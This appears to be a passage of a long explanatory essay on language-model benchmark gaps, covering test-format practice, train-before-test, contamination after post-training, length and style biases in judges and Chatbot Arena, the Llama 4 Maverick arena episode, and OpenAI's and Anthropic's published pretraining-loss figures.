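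Two further experiments make the explanation more convincing. In the first, the team fine-tuned some of the older models on the test task, which gave them a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over untouched copies. The lead disappeared when the team then fine-tuned both groups on the task. In the second, the team rescored MMLU without showing the options, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. Newer models no longer had a significant lead, although the questions tested the same facts. On ARC and HellaSwag, which testers usually score in this way, newer models had no lead until the team converted the questions to multiple choice. Practice with lettered options can explain this pattern more easily than memorised test items can.

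The evidence is weaker for GSM8K than the table suggests. A separate causal analysis estimated that newer models had zero advantage from anything other than test-task training, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so a real advantage of up to about 6 points would fit the data. On MMLU the standard error was only 0.9 points.

The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH also shrank less. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. When the team cut MMLU-Pro questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap was not significant. Some of the lead that newer models keep on the full version is therefore probably due to the mismatch in practice questions, though these models may also know a little more.

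### Claims about web text

After the same fine-tuning, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families scored about the same on MMLU for a given amount of compute. Before it, Pythia scored at chance and Qwen 1.5 did best for its compute. That ranking matched the amount of training text, which was 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 2.4 to 4 trillion for Qwen 1.5, so one could easily credit web text for a gap like this. But Qwen 1.5 also had instruction data in its pre-training, and Pythia's collection probably held very little.

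The volume of text can still matter. For models of equal size, compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, and scores still rose with compute after the adjustment, although the lead beyond what compute predicts disappeared. A developer can still argue that training on twice as much text raised its model's MMLU score, but should estimate the effect from adjusted scores. An unadjusted lead doesn't support a claim that the developer's web text was better per token.

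The same caution applies to crediting a gap to the language of the training text. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Equal fine-tuning removed that difference too.

The effects of data volume and test preparation are also hard to separate completely, because a larger crawl contains more quizzes and exam papers. Some of the benefit of more web text may therefore come from practice with the test format.

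Format practice seems to explain less on at least one open-ended benchmark. In *How2Everything*, Chang and colleagues found that mature checkpoints gained more, and took this as evidence that post-training had taught more than the expected form of a practical answer.

### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the remedy to 61 base and chat models and 24 datasets. They fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

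They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks, this is the number of model pairs that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed, on average, on 76 per cent of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The short-answer version of Natural Questions had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

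The remaining differences between models seem to come largely from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have trained on. The models' rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78. However, the largest models in the study have about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, which makes high agreement more likely. Agreement would probably be lower among models of equal size.

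The choice of practice material is a weak point. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset was used. Wang and Heckel also object that MMLU's practice set is largely reading comprehension, although MMLU tests knowledge.

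Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. A model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then answers each of the others 32 times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, so those questions need no answer key. In published results, fine-tuned versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After this training the gap nearly disappeared, although versions that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much stronger R1 model stayed ahead.

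Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artifacts of familiarity with the task. The 27 points came from other teams' tests, so the before-and-after comparison is rough. One could also describe what they did as a short, successful round of post-training on the base model. Their result is good evidence that the base model was already close to these abilities, but the original post-training still made those abilities available to users.

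### Potential and everyday use

One objection is that people use chat models as released. If model B answers exam questions better than model A today, knowing that A could catch up after fine-tuning on 100,000 questions helps a user little.

Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released is the right way to judge whether they are ready for use. They say that giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing measures its potential, which matters to someone choosing a base model or checkpoint to develop further. They add that companies often adapt models before deploying them, and that no benchmark matches a user's application exactly. Since rankings of released models conflict even between tests of the same skill, a lead on one test may not carry over to the user's task.

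I find this persuasive for developers but less so for people who use a chat model without changing it.

Skill at answering in the required form is part of what they are getting. The adjusted scores are more useful for explaining the cause of a gap, because they show how much of it brief practice can close. They don't show whether the leading model got that practice in pre-training or post-training. Finding out requires adjusted and unadjusted scores for the base models as well as the chat models.

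The method also has practical limits. Many benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add, in the 2024 version of their paper, that if a developer has trained its model on proprietary task data, outsiders may be unable to give other models the same preparation.

### Leaked test items after post-training

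Equal fine-tuning may bring out the effects of contamination, which it is not designed to remove. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They trained two versions of each model, one on data with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items scattered through the first 2 billion tokens, and one on data without those items. They then gave both versions the same post-training, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, on the benchmarks' official training questions, with no test items.

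The contaminated models' scores jumped after training on the test items, then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, their lead over the clean versions was close to zero. The lead returned after post-training and was more than 2 points in nearly every case, and up to 4.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also led, by a smaller margin, on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which suggests that they had learned something more general from the leaked items. GSM-Plus is weak evidence for this because it consists of altered GSM8K questions. HumanEval, a separate programming test, is a better check.

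An audit of the base models alone would have found almost nothing wrong. An investigator who then saw a gap between the chat models might attribute it to better alignment, when the cause was test items that one model had been trained on billions of tokens earlier. Auditors therefore need to test for contamination again after post-training.

The individual gaps are small given the size of the test. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so at 60 per cent accuracy the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two models is about 3.7 points, not counting chance differences between training runs. The consistency of the gaps across models is more persuasive than any single result.

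Post-training doesn't always help a model recall leaked test items. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test. Fine-tuning on MATH's training questions improved the prediction of test solutions in models trained on fewer than 10 copies, but worsened it in those trained on more, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. These models were far smaller and were assessed by prediction error, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

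Contamination during reinforcement learning is harder to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detection methods did little better than guessing and proposes one that does better.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers release chat models A and B, which are the same size, and B's developer says that B leads on MMLU because it was trained on more web text. An outside team fine-tunes both chat models and their base models on the same 100,000 multiple-choice questions, none of them from MMLU. All the scores in this example are invented.

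| MMLU score | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, as released | 54 | 65 | 11 |
| Chat models, as released | 62 | 72 | 10 |
| Base models, after the same fine-tuning | 68 | 71 | 3 |
| Chat models, after the same fine-tuning | 70 | 73 | 3 |

Training on practice questions closed 8 of the 11 points between the base models and 7 of the 10 between the chat models. Such a small amount of training is unlikely to have taught A the missing facts in 57 subjects. More probably, A already knew many of the answers but was worse at choosing among lettered options, and B had practised this before post-training, perhaps in mid-training. That would also explain the first two rows, which seem to support the developer because the gap existed before post-training and hardly changed after it.

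The remaining 3 points could come from B's wider knowledge or from leaked MMLU questions, since practice on other exams would not give A those answers. To check, the team writes new questions on the same subjects at the same difficulty and tests both fine-tuned chat models on them. If B's lead falls to 1 point, leaked questions probably account for about 2 of the 3. If it stays at 3, better knowledge from pre-training becomes the most likely explanation. The team would still need to repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds, and could not yet say whether the cause was more text, better text or longer training.

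## What judges reward in open-ended answers

Developers can train a model to suit the judge of an open-ended benchmark. A wide gap between two models may therefore reflect the judge's preferences in length, layout and tone more than a difference in ability.

### From votes to a rating

AlpacaEval, as described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), compares every model with the same baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on a fixed set of 805 requests. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers to each request and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities times 100, so the baseline would score 50 against itself.

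Chatbot Arena, which its operators later renamed LMArena and then Arena, has no fixed opponent. Visitors write their own requests, and most pairs of models meet rarely or never. The site therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A should beat B two times in three and C four times in five, even if A and C are never compared directly. The published rating is the logarithm of the strength, on a scale where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of votes, excluding ties.

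Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the formula works only if the conditions of comparison stay the same. In the arena, those conditions change. Russian requests, for example, rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed reordered the ranking. An arena gap between two models can therefore depend partly on when people voted on them.

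Live votes are also too slow and expensive to guide day-to-day development, which is why developers use language models as judges.

### Length

Dubois and colleagues asked several chat models to answer either as briefly or in as much detail as possible, and recorded the win rates. Each cell of the table gives the win rate before and after correcting for length.

| Model | Brief answers | Standard prompt | Detailed answers |
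|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt shifted GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points with no change to its weights. Many gaps that people attribute to pre-training data or alignment are much smaller.

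The correction is a regression. It predicts the judge's preference from three things:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction).

The model term measures how good the tested model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each request is. The length term is φ · tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by its standard deviation, and φ is fitted for each model. Tanh flattens out, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted preferences over all 805 requests. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models had written equally long answers.

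Correcting for answer length can reverse a gap. With standard prompts, Mixtral led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 2.5 points before the correction and trailed it by 6.5 points afterward. Across the leaderboard, proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, tended to rise. The biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with human or AI feedback, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

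Corrected win rates also matched Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. That improvement could be chance (p = 0.07), and arena voters also favour long answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the corrected rates measure competence. The correction also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama 3 8B model trained to obey length limits scored from 23 to 29 per cent on the corrected measure, depending on the length it was told to aim for.

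### Layout and tone

The arena's operators added a similar correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the Bradley-Terry regression to

P(left answer wins) = logistic(β_left − β_right + γ · z),

where β is the logarithm of a model's strength, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ gives the weight voters put on each. The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, the team divided the difference by the sum, so that 500 tokens against 520 counts as nearly equal (0.02) and 20 against 40 as very different (0.33).

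With style held constant, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length was by far the most influential style factor.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) measured the effects of emoji and tone as well as length and layout, using a Gemini model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Length had a weight of 0.238, about eight times that of headings (0.029), the largest of the layout features. A very positive tone had about the same weight as headings, a neutral tone counted against an answer (−0.026), and emoji made almost no difference. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.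 Neither percentage is adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so a strong model with a cheerful tone would inflate the 64 per cent figure.

Corrections of this kind have become common. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena whose ratings adjust for answer length, formatting and loading time. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the confidence intervals, which discourages people from explaining differences that may be due to chance.

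Votes reflect more than style. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed arena votes the way economists analyse purchases and found that models that did better on benchmarks also had higher perceived quality. Voters differed mainly over readability, length, tone and formatting. A large difference in ability will therefore usually show up in the ratings, but style could easily decide between two models of similar ability.

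Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in the matter, gives a harsher assessment. Its staff examined 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one case, the voter had preferred an answer with an invented line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. Random votes would have produced about the same rate of disagreement, but they could not produce ratings that track benchmark performance, as Caoui found arena ratings do. Either the sample was unusual or Surge's staff applied a very different standard from the voters.

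Model judges have the same weakness. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the mathematics answers of the model that got fewer right.

### Imitating ChatGPT

The best-known demonstration that style can be mistaken for knowledge is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). After the first Llama models appeared, several groups fine-tuned them on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA 7B and 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

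In a blind comparison on 255 requests, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the answers from the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT as good as or better than ChatGPT's. Training on more conversations soon stopped improving these ratings, and it did not improve scores on MMLU or on tests of programming and factual recall.

The imitation model learned ChatGPT's style very well from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the original LLaMA used a list 13 per cent of the time and the imitation model 81 per cent. When ChatGPT answered the same request again, it used a list 83 per cent of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a reinforcement-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

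The team also made a narrower training set of 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of real Natural Questions questions answered correctly.

| | No imitation data | ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT-written factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The drop in the middle column may reflect longer answers rather than forgotten facts, because the test required an exact match with a short accepted answer and the conversations had taught the models to write at length. For the same reason, some of the gain in the last column probably comes from practice in answering briefly. The safer conclusion is that the broad conversations greatly improved judges' ratings without visibly improving the models' knowledge.

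Moving to a larger base model, by contrast, raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones. However, they used size as a stand-in for base-model quality, so the experiment supports the view that pre-training matters in general but provides little evidence about the amount of web text.

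Imitating stronger models has since worked better, at least for reasoning. The Qwen2.5-Math models that DeepSeek trained on R1 outputs kept their lead in Wang and Heckel's tests when other fine-tuned versions lost theirs. FuseChat's nearly unchanged MMLU-Pro score suggests that the 2023 result has held up better for knowledge.

### Private tests and arena data

Developers can also use the arena to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes on 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under false names and published a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 variants and Meta tested 27.

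Keeping the best of several scores helps even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score above their true level by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of 10 will be about 1.5s above the average and the best of 27 about 2s above it. The benefit depends heavily on s, which is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that they chose s arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that 50 tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

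An 11-point lead means winning 51.6 per cent of votes, a gap hardly worth explaining. But the 11-point estimate accounts only for luck. Voters also really do like some variants more than others, and new votes do not remove the advantage of picking the favorite. LMArena considers picking the favorite a legitimate use, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Still, unlike a developer with one attempt, a developer with 27 has in effect added a round of preference optimisation based on the preferences of the arena's visitors.

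To see how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model to LMArena twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the two scores do not really conflict, because their confidence intervals overlap. A 17-point gap between two different models with similarly few votes may therefore also be due to chance.

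Developers whose models appear often in the arena collect more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of the data, and that 7.3 per cent of the requests from December 2024 recurred word for word in January 2025. To measure how much such data help, they fine-tuned one 7B base model three times with the same settings and number of steps, varying only the share of arena conversations in the training data. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the arena, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

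| Share of arena data in fine-tuning | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The base model was the same in every row, so post-training accounts for the whole 26-point gap in win rate. The three models would have scored about the same on an exam.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model as judge, so it cannot show that a model would gain as much in the arena. ArenaHard's rankings correlate with the arena's at 98.6 per cent across models that developers trained in many different ways, but a model trained specifically on arena conversations could gain more on ArenaHard than with live voters. A flat MMLU score does not prove that the gain was superficial either, because the model may have become better at the kinds of thing that arena visitors ask for. Someone would have to check the answers for errors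 to find out.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an arena score of 1417. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version ranked second, while the released version ranked 32nd when the arena's operators tested it a few days later.

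The experimental version of Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. The arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

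The same voters ranked two chat models with the same name, and presumably the same base model, 30 places apart. If the base model was the same, pre-training data cannot explain the difference, which makes this close to a natural experiment on post-training.

Style, at least as the arena measured it, explains only part of the gap in rank between the experimental and released versions. Correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the released version. Adding corrections for tone and emoji also lowered its rank. The rest of the gap could come from better answers or from a kind of charm that the regression did not capture.

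Several other things remain unknown:

- Whether the two versions share exactly the same base model. Meta did not release the experimental weights, so outsiders cannot check.
- How the experimental version would do on exams or short-answer recall. The published comparisons contain only its answers to arena visitors.
- Whether Meta chose it from the 27 private variants because of its score, in which case luck played some part.
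- How large the gap is in practical terms. The Decoder notes that scores in the arena are often very close, so 30 places may amount to fewer points than it seems.
- Whether technical faults held the released version back. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed early complaints about quality on hosting services that had not yet set the model up properly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets.

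Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Maverick's advertised exam scores and arena score therefore did not describe a single chat model. The released version did respectably on tests with more objective grading, ranking 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, although that list and the arena's contain different models.

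### Preference and correctness

The uncorrected score can be defended because people use a chat model to get answers they can read and act on, and a clear layout or a friendly tone may be a large part of what they want. If alignment makes a model write that way and users prefer the result, the gain is a real effect of alignment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and that a regression cannot fully separate the two. If post-training taught a model to explain its reasoning, correcting for length by setting the length term to zero subtracts part of what post-training achieved.

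The uncorrected score is the right measure of how much alignment changed what people choose, but it is misleading as a measure of which model knows more. Many of Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers could not tell that the answers were wrong, and users who would have chosen differently after checking the facts have not really expressed a preference for style over accuracy.

Grading the same answers for correctness gives a second score that presentation affects less. Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 count factual errors separately from rating how satisfied a user would be, and the two measures responded to different changes in the model. *How2Everything* likewise used a judge that checked only for failures that would stop someone from completing a task. Answer format can still affect correctness scores. The Decoder reports that the overall score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick,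 rose from 36 to 43 when the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid reply to multiple-choice questions.

An experimenter could separate the effects of content and presentation by having an editor rewrite model A's answers in model B's style, and B's in A's, without adding, removing or correcting any claim. A judge would then compare the original and rewritten answers from both models with the same baseline.

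| | In A's style | In B's style |
|---|---|---|
| A's content | 30 | 44 |
| B's content | 33 | 48 |

B leads A by 18 points as released, but only 3 or 4 of those come from content, depending on which swap comes first. The other 14 or 15 come from presentation, which post-training or even a system prompt could supply. The content points may not be due to pre-training, because post-training can also change what a model includes. They may not reflect accuracy either. If a fact-checker found more errors in B's answers than in A's, the judge would be rewarding B for claims that only sound informative.

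## What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about their own models

Most methods for separating the effects of pre-training and post-training need the base model's weights, or at least its scores. The developers of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude usually release neither. Outsiders could see that OpenAI's o3 did much better on benchmarks than the earlier GPT-4o, but they couldn't tell whether the improvement came from a better base model or from post-training.

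On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He released the figures to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to the proposal on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Laboratories rarely share such figures, which show competitors how good their base models are.

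### Pretraining loss

On held-out text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, a base model's pretraining loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 as it reaches them. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.3.

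OpenAI's figures are losses, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37 per cent chance, and GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent.

Loss is useful for attributing gaps because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its loss either. If two chat models have the same loss but very different benchmark scores, the difference probably arose after pre-training.

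The loss figures are comparable only within one laboratory. Each developer measures loss on its own text, and the result also depends on how the tokenizer splits that text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file is 900, so its loss per token is 0.90. If another tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. So a lower figure from either OpenAI or Anthropic would not show that its base model is better.

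### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare loss with ability, Kaplan used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method for combining benchmarks comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A simple average would not work, because developers test their models on different sets of benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The index instead assumes that

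expected score of model m on benchmark b = logistic(s_b · (θ_m − d_b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, which becomes its index value. The benchmark has difficulty d and slope s, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The fit estimates these values for all models and benchmarks together, using every available pair of model and benchmark. The index can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks.

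On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 130 on the index should score 12 per cent and a model at 150 should score 88 per cent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, both would score above 98 per cent, so it would be hard to tell from their scores which was more able.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. The method requires benchmark scores between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out tests with ratings like Chatbot Arena's and can't explain gaps in what people prefer. It also isn't a test of factual recall, and developers can raise a model's score by training for popular benchmarks.

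According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic uses a modified copy of Epoch's software that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Outsiders can't check those internal results, but they can check whether Epoch's public index has the same pattern.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the comparisons Kaplan drew from the two companies' figures. The last column adds Epoch AI's public values, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

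| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
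| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

The two indices never differ by more than two points here. They share software and some data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic's choice of internal benchmarks produced the pattern.

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch's. Epoch's values imply scores of about 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 81 per cent for o3 on the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140. When it launched the index, Epoch found that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. By that rule, o3 should manage tasks about 13 times as long as GPT-4o can.

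The Sonnet comparison is smaller, and its first step could be noise because Epoch's interval for Claude 3.6 Sonnet just includes 130. The second step, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is clearer because the intervals do not overlap.

### What happened after pre-training

These comparisons are strong evidence that a wide gap can open between chat models without any visible improvement in the base model. According to Faisal's summary, Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

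Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes, however, that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and long written reasoning within the same few months. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 and o3 reason first. Some of their lead therefore comes from thinking for longer, although they presumably learned to use that time well through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was likewise the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

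The gains are also narrower than a general improvement in capability. Epoch found a clear acceleration with reasoning models on its index, on a set of mathematics tests and on the length of programming tasks. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Programs can check answers in mathematics and coding, so developers can easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks without such checks.

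The o1 and o3 results are weak evidence that a general-purpose alignment stage causes benchmark gaps. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as covering solving science problems and writing code, as well as being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Training on mathematics problems could produce most of the 22-point difference even if the two models were aligned identically for general conversation.

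Equal loss is what one would expect if OpenAI had built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model or a close relative, but it doesn't prove that the base models were the same. Loss is an average over one collection of text, and different base models can have the same average. Mid-training data like those that improved Olmo 3's mathematics might barely change a model's loss on ordinary code and still make later reinforcement learning far more effective. Lu and colleagues found a similar delayed effect on refusals.

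### GPT-4.5 and the missing combination

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, but its index value was 12 points lower on Anthropic's scale and 9 points lower on Epoch's. Ranking the two models by loss would therefore give the wrong order for their benchmark scores.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is a fairer test of pre-training, since neither reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and it scored 9 or 10 points higher, as the pre-training explanation predicts. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months later and had probably improved its post-training in the meantime.

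Three OpenAI models come close to filling three cells of the four-way comparison that splits a gap between base models and post-training recipes. GPT-4o has the weaker base and a conventional recipe, o3 has the weaker base and a reasoning recipe, and GPT-4.5 has the better base and a conventional recipe. The missing model would combine GPT-4.5's base with o3's post-training. If the two improvements added up, it would score 159 on Anthropic's index (127 + 22 + 10) and about 156 on Epoch's. A higher score would mean that reinforcement learning improves a better base model more, as it did in *How2Everything*.

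GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is only a partial substitute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as giving it about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and Epoch's index puts it at 158.7, 21 points above GPT-4.5. That lead at a similar loss repeats the main finding. But OpenAI had more than a year after GPT-4.5 to improve its reinforcement learning, so the extra points over 156 can't be credited to the better base.

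### Pachocki's and Kaplan's readings

Pachocki thinks the many methods developers apply after pre-training are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. He describes such a predictor as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text better needs fewer bits to store it. GPT-4o's base model, with a loss of 0.904, could store OpenAI's test text in about 1.30 bits per token, and GPT-4.5's could do so in about 1.26. To compress text well, a model has to learn whatever regularities help predict it, from grammar to the logic of a program.

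Raschka puts a similar view in terms of knowledge: pre-training supplies it, and post-training lets the model use it.

Pachocki also says that, as loss fell, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. This order of events fits his account but doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning during those years, and such training helps most in mathematics.

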